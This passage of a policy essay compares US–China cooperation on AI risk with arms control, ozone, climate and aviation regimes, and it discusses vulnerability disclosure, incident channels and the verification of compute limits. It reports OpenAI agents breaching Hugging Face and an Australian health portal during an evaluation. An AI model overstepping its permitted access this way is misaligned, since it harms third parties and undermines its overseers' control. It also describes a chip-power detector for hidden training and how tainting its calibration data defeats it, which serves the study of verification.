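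Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. The results for those projects show how much slower repair is than discovery:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
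| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic expected more patches, since most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow its reports. Most of these figures come from the company itself, though Mozilla separately found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

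Software makers learn of the flaws first, and ordinary users learn of them only after a patch exists or the waiting period runs out. Until then, users in every country are exposed to flaws that only a small group knows about. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people.

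### Who was left out

China was outside the project. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products there, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). At a meeting in Singapore in the spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The request was not a formal one from the Chinese government, but American officials thought Beijing had probably approved it, and it alarmed National Security Council staff, according to Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic*.

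Officials in Beijing fear that the United States could use Mythos and similar models as weapons, people familiar with their thinking told Bloomberg in a report carried by The Business Times. The officials also asked why Anthropic would not let China use the models for normal purposes.

The exclusion was only partial. Glasswing's model, Mythos, is a club good, which Anthropic and the US government can keep from anyone they choose. The repairs are much closer to a public good, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, Chinese users of the same software can install the fix too. China still lacks early knowledge of the flaws and the chance to use Mythos on software that only Chinese organisations run.

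American allies found that they too could lose access. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign entities anywhere. The company temporarily disabled both before reaching a settlement with the administration. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been due to join Glasswing but learned that it no longer could.

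China may not need access for long. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has predicted a Chinese model at the level of Mythos before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one by February 2027, according to ChinaTalk. The United States and China would then both be able to find flaws in the same software, and each would have to decide what to do with them.

### A flaw is also a weapon

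Suppose a state discovers a flaw in software that both it and its rival use. The flaw is worth 20 to the state as a secret weapon, but the state would lose 100 if someone else found it and attacked first. It should tell the software's maker if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above 20%. Cheap AI tools make it more likely that others will find the flaw, which strengthens the case for disclosure. To that extent, better AI gives rivals a stronger common interest in fixing such flaws.

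But a state might be able to quietly protect its own systems first. If that cuts its possible loss from 100 to 10, keeping the flaw secret is the better choice even if someone else is certain to find it. A state with early access to a tool like Mythos is well placed to do this. Anthropic set up Glasswing to get flaws repaired, but Beijing cannot see what American agencies with access do with any flaws they find.

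Secrets of this kind can leak. In May 2017 an attack called WannaCry disrupted British hospitals and also hit computers in Russia and China. Microsoft said the tools behind it had been stolen from the US National Security Agency, and the US government blamed North Korea for the attack. A flaw that one state had kept as a weapon harmed that state's allies and rivals.

Most attacks on infrastructure are more selective. A state can attack an enemy's power grid and leave an ally's alone, so it can choose who benefits from its restraint, and that restraint is not a public good. The problem with retaliation in safety does not arise either, because the victim can respond against the attacker alone. Agreements not to attack infrastructure are therefore ordinary security agreements of the kind that Lipson and Jervis studied, and their main weakness is slow detection. The American and British governments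 took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

### The UN norm and its record

Governments have had such an understanding for over a decade. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for how states should act in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not, contrary to its obligations under international law, carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. That December the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the group's report, and members reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

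In December 2015, a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and the NotPetya malware, and Russia denied involvement. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis. China rejected the accusation, and in October 2025 it accused the National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time.

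This is a poor record, although nobody can count the attacks the norm prevented. The wording is loose enough that a government whose hackers are waiting inside a power company's network can claim to have kept to the norm, because they have not yet damaged anything. Each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, and no UN body rules on breaches or authorises a response.

### Harm that neither government intended

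The norm also covers only what states do on purpose or knowingly support, and two of the most troubling incidents of 2026 did not fit that description. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported the breach by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which had reached some internal data and credentials. The company promised to contact any partners or customers it found were affected. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, which matters well beyond the United States because developers in many countries, including China, publish and download models there.

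Five days later OpenAI (2026) published its own statement, saying the breach happened during an evaluation of its models. By 29 July it had outside advisers checking what the models had done in both companies' networks and whether they had affected anyone else. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to the US broadcaster VOA. An American company's system had therefore affected a foreign government, though nothing suggests that Washington wanted this to happen.

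Neither the United States nor China gains from accidents like these or from criminals using AI to attack a bank. The two countries share an interest in preventing such harm, much as they do with loss of control, though the harm is smaller. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, argues that cooperation against misuse by criminals and terrorists should be easier because it does not require either country to limit its own AI development. Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the same collection, doubts that such efforts will succeed while the major powers are using advanced technology against one another.

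O'Hanlon's doubt applies even to reporting accidents, since a full account of how an AI agent entered a hospital's network may reveal a flaw that the other government could exploit. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

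## How nuclear weapons, ozone, climate and aviation compare

The planned US–China channel for AI incidents has a well-known predecessor in the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Messages between the two governments took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in June 1963 they agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. Supporters of AI cooperation often cite such precedents. Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) lists ozone, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as shared threats that states with very different world views have found ways to tackle. But some of these efforts succeeded far better than others, and the four tests help to explain why.

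### Nuclear arms

The hotline didn't limit either side's weapons, and neither side could gain by cheating, because the line was useful only if both governments answered it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires much more. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Suppliers can refuse to sell reactors and fuel to a country that won't accept inspections, so this part of the bargain works somewhat like a trade agreement.

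President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, because many countries that could have built a bomb were already under American or Soviet protection. The treaty's inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

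Limits on the American and Soviet arsenals resemble the repeated tariff game more closely. Each side could answer a breach by building more weapons. From 1972 each could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, and later treaties added inspections on the ground. The last of them, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Limits that high made cheating less dangerous, because a government that secretly deployed another 100 warheads would have exceeded its limit by about 6%, and its rival would still have had hundreds to fire back.

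New START also lasted for a while without inspections. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia stopped sending the data the treaty required, and the United States withheld some of its own data in response, much as a WTO member suspends a concession. Yet both governments said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

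New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the US and Russian nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over fifty years. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement proposed no limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and gave no timetable for the talks, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

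The three leaders did repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Few dangers are more widely shared, but the governments still bargain over who should give up what. Trump said that morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether the United States will scrap 2,000 of its own. The governments also let other disputes interrupt the talks. The Arms Control Association says that Washington broke off its strategic dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and that China declined to follow up on a November 2023 meeting because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

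### Naval encounters

One Cold War agreement held up better under such strains. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. They agreed to avoid collisions, use standard signals and stay out of each other's formations. They also agreed not to simulate attacks or shine searchlights on each other's bridges. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances but accepted general rules of conduct when the Americans refused, as Moss recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

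Neither navy gave up a ship. An officer whose vessel was harassed knew at once, and his own side could respond in kind without harassing anyone else. Both navies also wanted to avoid losing sailors or starting a war because a captain had misjudged a turn. But restraint had a drawback, since a crew that keeps its distance learns less about the ship it is watching.

The agreement had no court or penalties and relied on an annual meeting where each navy raised its complaints. The 1980 meeting tested this arrangement. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter had asked the Senate to delay a vote on a new treaty limiting nuclear arms. In April 1980, by American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the naval agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing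 About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that Moscow might then claim the agreement had been broken and needed renegotiating, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

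In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said the agreement had worked very well. He said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped, and that the Americans in turn had changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was judging an agreement his own navy ran, but eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar ones with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The rules have not prevented every dangerous encounter. In 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook, and in 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

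Rivals can therefore agree on preventing accidents while they continue to build weapons, and such an agreement may survive a crisis that stops them from limiting those weapons. These agreements are the most encouraging precedent for an AI incident channel. The comparison is weaker on detection, because when two ships collide both crews know about it, whereas a developer that briefly loses control of a system inside its own network may be the only one who knows.

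### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful treaty against a shared danger. Scientists had linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, to the thinning of the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The ozone layer is a public good, so no government can withhold its protection from a state that keeps making CFCs.

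The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and the treaty provided for bans on importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out would save the cost of switching chemicals but lose customers and suppliers. *Earth stewardship* draws on Barrett's work to explain how such incentives can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

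Suppose that complying costs a country 3 units a year more than it gains from its own cuts in CFCs, and that each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.1 units a year. The country stays out if there are 20 members, because it loses only 2 units in trade, but joins if there are 40, because staying out would cost it 4. The tipping point is 30 members, and each new member after that makes staying out still more expensive. To guard against too small a start, the Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

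Penalties alone would have been harsh on poorer countries, which had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators too. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for this kind of help. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability.

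Every UN member eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Scientists could check the results by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down and emissions fell. The breach took years to find, but that was soon enough because the ozone layer recovers over decades.

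Since nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, nobody can say how much its trade bans contributed. The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to a danger that was easy to explain, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits large enough that some influential states would have gained by acting alone. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. AI differs from CFCs in that a government asked to hold back on it has no harmless substitute to buy.

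Still, ozone does not fit a sharp division between commercial and shared-risk cooperation. States faced a common danger, but they used market access to enforce compliance and money to persuade reluctant states to join. If AI cooperation took the same form, it would address a different problem from trade cooperation but use the same means of enforcement.

### Climate

Climate change threatens every country too, and governments have met about it almost every year since 1995. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* summarises an argument by Hovi and colleagues that a successful climate treaty has to give countries reasons to join with demanding commitments, to stay in and to comply. Kyoto did poorly on all three. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada, which was going to miss its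 target, withdrew in 2011. A member that emitted too much was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period, but it had a say in its next target and could leave before the penalty applied.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding targets. Each government sets its own target, reports on its progress and faces no penalty for falling short. This attracted nearly every country but left most of their promises vulnerable to domestic politics. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes a judgment that the Kyoto Protocol was "a largely ineffective treaty" and notes that global emissions rose despite all the conferences.

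Sharing the danger of climate change is not enough to make states cut emissions, because a stable climate is a public good. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of harm worldwide, the world gains from the cut. But a country that would suffer 5% of that harm avoids only $10 of it, so it does nothing unless others pay it or cut as well. A state that retaliated in kind by emitting more would also hurt itself, as it would if it retaliated by dropping AI precautions. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* makes this point about environmental coalitions.

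AI differs from climate in ways that could help cooperation. Two countries develop most of the strongest systems, whereas every economy emits carbon. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, each government would also lose everything it had, not a 5% share, and a loss that large can make acting alone worthwhile, as in the race examples. But climate scientists can measure emissions and agree closely on their effects, while AI researchers still dispute how likely the worst outcome is. Countries have missed their climate goals despite this better evidence, which should lower expectations of what a warning from AI scientists can achieve by itself.

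Much of the progress in climate policy has come through parallel action and trade. Cheaper solar panels and batteries give governments their own reasons to use them. The European Union now charges for the carbon in some imports, which puts pressure on its trading partners, as the ozone treaty did. *Earth stewardship* describes a related proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate club whose members would give each other trade benefits and refuse them to outsiders.

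### Civil aviation

Aircraft makers and airlines compete fiercely, often with subsidies from their governments, yet they follow common safety rules. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards, and national regulators apply them to their own airlines and factories. Member states must recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if the issuing country meets those standards.

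A crash can frighten passengers away from other airlines, and a fault in one aircraft may exist in thousands more, so companies and governments gain by sharing what they learn from accidents. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed and built may send experts. Under ICAO's rules, the purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. After a Chinese airliner crashed in March 2022, American investigators helped the Chinese authorities read its flight recorders, although relations between the two governments were poor. China had still not published a final report three years later, so common rules did not guarantee that it would share its findings.

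Governments enforce aviation rules mainly by controlling access to their airports. The US regulator assesses how well other countries supervise their airlines, and carriers from a country that fails cannot add new routes to the United States. The EU publishes a list of airlines it bans. Both can act without waiting for a world body, and the penalty falls on carriers that want to fly to the US or the EU.

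Regulators can protect their own passengers even if others do nothing. On 11 March 2019, after the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that together killed 346 people, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The United States followed two days later. The crashes also exposed a weakness in mutual recognition, because foreign regulators had relied on an American certificate for a design with a fatal flaw. Many examined the repaired aircraft for themselves before letting it fly again.

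*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar scheme for AI. An international body would certify that a country supervised its AI developers properly, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from countries without a certificate. The idea of certifying national oversight comes from aviation, and the trade restriction works like the one in the ozone treaty.

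Aviation shows that commercial rivals can share safety rules when accidents hurt them all. But the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, which regulators can tell apart from civilian ones. That line would be harder to draw for AI, because armies and businesses may use the same model. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, each of which was terrible but limited. A state could hardly investigate a permanent loss of control over AI and then correct the design, so learning from failures suits ordinary AI accidents better than the catastrophe that the race models describe.

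### Checking an AI agreement

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, helped prepare the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi backed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) sees some merit in comparing AI with nuclear arms control, but gives five reasons why AI is different: verification is harder, the same model has peaceful and harmful uses, threats do not come only from states, private companies lead development, and people disagree about how far the technology will advance.

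He considers counting missiles with detectable signatures very different from counting algorithms and discovering everything they can do. The contrast is fair, but arms negotiators did not always count what worried them most either. The first US–Soviet limits covered missile launchers because satellites could see launchers but not warheads. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, which made the number of launchers a worse guide to the danger. Training compute would be a similarly flawed proxy for the danger from AI.

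An inspector checking a limit on compute would have to establish whether data centres accurately report what their chips did, and whether the country has undeclared chips or data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely separate ways to find out, so that a state would have to defeat several at once. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could use the human methods soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical ones until much more research and testing is done.

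How long that would take depends on the method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose devices there and build a data centre that both sides trusted to run checks without exposing secrets. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined 20 possible mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. One of these is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to spread them widely, or about five and a half to eight years in all. Devices added to existing chips avoid some of that wait, but the one proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O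 Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which would record a cluster's data traffic, is only a schematic design.

A laboratory test published in November 2026 gives a better idea of how sensors might detect secret AI training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector built using only recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches when the chip was secretly training a model. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

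The detector was easy to defeat, however. Its alarm was calibrated on 340 stretches of permitted work, and adding 18 stretches of training to that set made it miss one form of hidden training completely. An operator who secretly ran training while inspectors made their first recordings could therefore defeat it without setting off alarms. The test also used a small model on a single chip, while a large training run uses thousands of chips. It did not include an operator who kept adapting to the detector.

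Better instruments might not resolve disputes over verification. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection. Spying was part of the problem, since an inspector looking for tests may learn other secrets at the site.

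Daley thinks this problem could reinforce itself in AI. Records of how a rival uses its chips might reveal when its laboratories run experiments or how fast it could mobilise computing power for a war. The rival would therefore restrict access, which would raise doubts about its compliance and lead opponents of the agreement to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI analysis makes cheating easier to find but also extracts more secrets from the same records. He suggests starting with an agreement to declare large training runs, which would give each side warning without limiting its development, and he lists losing reciprocal market access as a possible penalty for cheating.

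Sullivan's point about verification therefore holds for now, though how strongly depends on what states want to check. Large training runs leave physical traces, but agreements on how armies use AI would be much harder to verify, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers limits on AI in nuclear command unlikely for this reason. Lipson warns that security agreements need early detection of breaches. This is especially important if a trained model can be copied, because finding the breach afterwards would not undo it.

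### Dual use, accidents, companies and forecasts

Sullivan's second difference is that a fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, while a single AI model can advance science and help someone kill. The nuclear line was never as clear as he suggests. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But inspectors could count nuclear material, and suppliers could refuse to sell it. Biology is a closer parallel to AI. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley notes, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectorate.

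Analysts disagree about whether AI needs any input that states can keep from one another, as nuclear weapons need plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that it does not. Ansari considers advanced chips such an input because few companies can make them, but warns that this concentration may not last. Chips give states some control over who can build a powerful model, but not over who can run one after its weights have spread. A deeper difficulty is that governments want some of the dangerous uses for themselves. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) doubts that either Washington or Beijing would give up AI that can find new ways into an enemy's computers.

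Arms talks mostly concerned what states might do to each other, whereas AI could also help terrorists or act against its makers' intentions. Sullivan says this difference creates opportunities as well as difficulties, and the record supports him. The hotline and the naval agreement dealt with harm that neither government intended. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in Russia because it feared that others might steal them. This aid strengthened the weakest link, but Russia was poor and on good terms with Washington at the time, and Russia ended the main programme about two decades later.

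Private companies lead AI development in the United States. Before leaving office, Sullivan stressed to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the technology was growing outside government and the system of security clearances. Such a large private role is unusual for arms control, but private companies also made the CFCs and most of the world's airliners. In both industries, governments negotiated the rules and then imposed them at home. Washington's licensing order to Anthropic in June showed that it can impose rules on AI companies too. Having many companies involved makes an agreement slower to prepare and gives more people a chance to break it. It also gives governments more commercial penalties to use and increases the number of company employees who might report a breach.

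The last difference is uncertainty about where AI is heading. With nuclear weapons, Sullivan writes, governments basically knew what they were dealing with, whereas experts still dispute whether AI is a "normal" technology or close to superintelligence. Disputes about future technology have blocked agreements before. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over an American missile defence system that had been proposed but not built. The two sides still agreed the following year to scrap a whole category of missiles, after Moscow stopped insisting that any such deal also limit missile defence.

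The ozone treaty shows another way to handle uncertainty. Its first version only halved production of the main CFCs. As the science improved, members tightened the limits and agreed on a complete phase-out, using a procedure that let them adjust existing controls without negotiating a new treaty. States could revise AI rules in the same way, though they might have to do so every few months. But the threshold experiments suggest that governments unsure where the danger lies will leave more of the effort to others. Officials who negotiated the early nuclear agreements had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas AI has not yet caused mass deaths, a disadvantage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) includes in a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

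### The cases on the four tests

AI has three rows in the table because the answers differ for agreements to limit powerful systems, to report accidents and to spare infrastructure. The answers for trade and AI are based on the earlier sections.

| Case | Can members deny the benefit to a state that does not contribute? | Can a state answer a breach in proportion? | Can others see a breach in time? | Is restraint worth having if nobody returns it? |
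|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Yes | Yes, with tariffs | Usually | Often for small states, less often for large ones |
| US–Russian nuclear limits | Yes, each can rearm against the other | Yes, while both arsenals could survive an attack | Usually, with satellites and inspections | Only for weapons beyond what a state needs to deter attack |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Civilian technology yes, a safer world no | Sometimes, with sanctions | Usually, though inspectors missed Iraq | For states that feel safe without the bomb |
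| Naval encounters | Yes, a navy can harass only the offender | Yes | At once | Partly, since it avoids collisions but gives up intelligence |
| Ozone | The ozone layer no, trade yes | Yes, through trade | Within years, which was soon enough | Yes for some large states |
| Climate | No, unless members restrict trade | Only through trade or other issues | Yes | Seldom for cuts as deep as the problem needs |
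| Civil aviation | Yes, by closing airports | Yes, by restricting or banning airlines | Usually, but sometimes only after a crash | Usually, since it protects a state's own passengers |
| AI: limits on the most capable systems | Lower risk no, chips and markets yes | Not if the cheat gains a lasting lead | Not reliably yet | Only if a catastrophe is likely and bad enough |
| AI: reports of accidents | Yes | Yes, by withholding reports | Often not, if the developer stays silent | Little, since the state gives away information |
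| AI: not attacking infrastructure | Yes, a state can choose its targets | Usually, once the victim identifies the attacker | Often slowly | Seldom |

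## The case that rivalry outweighs shared risk

In most of the examples so far, a government accepts an agreement if the agreement leaves it better off. A government that faces a rival may also care which of them gains more. If it cares enough, it could reject an agreement that would make both countries safer, and the prospect of a shared AI disaster might do little to get them to cooperate.

### Gains that favour a rival

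The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument about cooperation in general in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). Keohane had explained how institutions help states by making cheating easier to spot. Grieco answered that a state may refuse a deal even when it is sure its partner will comply, because a partner that gains more could become a stronger enemy. He later applied the argument to trade by studying how the United States and the European Community carried out agreements on non-tariff barriers.

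The tariff game shows what a concern with relative gains does to enforcement. Suppose each state values an outcome at its own payoff minus *k* times its rival's. At *k* = 0 it ignores its rival's payoff, and at *k* = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two. Low tariffs on both sides are then worth 3 − 3*k* a round and high tariffs on both sides 1 − *k*. Cheating a cooperative partner is still worth 5, because the partner gets nothing. Under permanent reprisal, the condition for cooperation becomes

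δ ≥ (5 − (3 − 3*k*))/(5 − (1 − *k*)) = (2 + 3*k*)/(4 + *k*).

| *k* | Both keep tariffs low | Both keep tariffs high | Required discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At *k* = 1, low tariffs are worth no more than high ones, and no government, however patient, would resist cheating. Grieco's own formula subtracts a multiple of the gap between the two payoffs. A multiple of 1 there corresponds to *k* = 0.5 here. As the multiple grows, his formula approaches *k* = 1 but never reaches it.

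Uneven gains can also stop a deal before anyone cheats. At *k* = 0.5, a state rejects any deal that gives its rival more than twice what it gains itself. Trade negotiators adjust the terms until both sides can accept them.

In 1991, Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter much less once more than two states are involved. Suppose there are ten equal states, and each compares itself with the average of the other nine. If two of them sign a deal worth 2 to each, the partner's gain raises that average by only 2/9. Even at *k* = 1, where a state subtracts the others' average gain in full, each signatory values the deal at 2 − 2/9, or about 1.8. In a world of two states, the same deal would be worth nothing. Most trade takes place among many states, but the United States and China develop most of the strongest AI systems, so AI is close to the two-state case, where Snidal agreed that relative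 gains matter.

In Robert Powell's model, states care only about their own long-run welfare, and a rival's gain threatens that welfare if the rival can use it to attack without unacceptable losses. If war would be too destructive for any state to start, states can cooperate despite uneven gains. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so on this account *k*, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, should be low unless AI weakens nuclear deterrence.

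Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defences impenetrable. Fearon, whose bargaining model appears earlier, argues that states would defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Nobody can settle this yet, but Powell at least identifies in his reply what a government would need to know before deciding how much to worry about its rival's progress.

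### Does a shared disaster cancel out?

Taken literally, a concern with relative gains also makes a state give less weight to a shared catastrophe. If a state subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own, it counts a loss of C to both states as a loss of only (1 − *k*)C. At *k* = 1, it is indifferent to a disaster that ruins both countries equally.

In the earlier race example, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, racing against a pausing rival is now worth 0.85 − 0.15(1 − *k*)C, and a joint pause is worth 0.5(1 − *k*). A state prefers the joint pause when C is above the value in the middle column of the table.

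| *k* | C needed if the state offsets its own loss against its rival's | C needed if it counts its own loss in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 5.33 |
| 1 | No value is high enough | 5.67 |

The middle column makes little sense for Grieco's states, which worry about their rivals' power because they want to survive. They would have no reason to accept their own destruction just because their rival would die too. The right-hand column applies *k* only to winning and losing and counts the state's own share of a catastrophe in full. Even a government that otherwise cared only about its lead would then prefer a joint pause once C passed 5.67. Rivalry more than doubles the loss needed to make a pause preferable in this example, but extinction could still easily exceed it.

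Weighing a rival's losses against one's own makes more sense for smaller disasters. If a failure closed banks in both countries for a week, both governments would survive, and each might reasonably ask who would recover faster. A government that expected to suffer less might even see an advantage in the disruption. Relative gains are therefore a better reason to doubt that states will cooperate on protecting infrastructure than to doubt that they will cooperate on preventing loss of control.

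*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar formula to AI. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive "rivalry coefficient" with no assigned value. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that work on alignment, which means making systems act as people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each country therefore does as little of this work as it can, and both end up less safe than they would have chosen to be if they had decided jointly. They justify ranking rivalry above shared risk by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a later one.

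The conclusion depends more on the formula's lack of a term for a shared disaster than on rivalry. The formula counts only capability, and a country choosing its own level of caution takes its rival's capability as given, so it would race even without rivalry (ψ = 0).

The rivalry coefficient, ψ, affects how much each country loses from a matched slowdown. Suppose both countries give up 10 units of capability and ψ is 0.8. Each values its rival's restraint at 8, so its net loss is 2. At ψ = 1 the net loss is zero, and any concern at all about a disaster would justify the slowdown.

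This reverses the result for trade. Rivalry makes lower tariffs less attractive because they make the rival richer, but it makes a limit on AI more attractive because the limit holds the rival back. Arms treaties between enemies rest on the same reasoning. Cheating is still tempting, because a country that secretly kept its 10 units would benefit from its rival's compliance. A strong rivalry can therefore make governments want a limit while making each more afraid that the other will break it.

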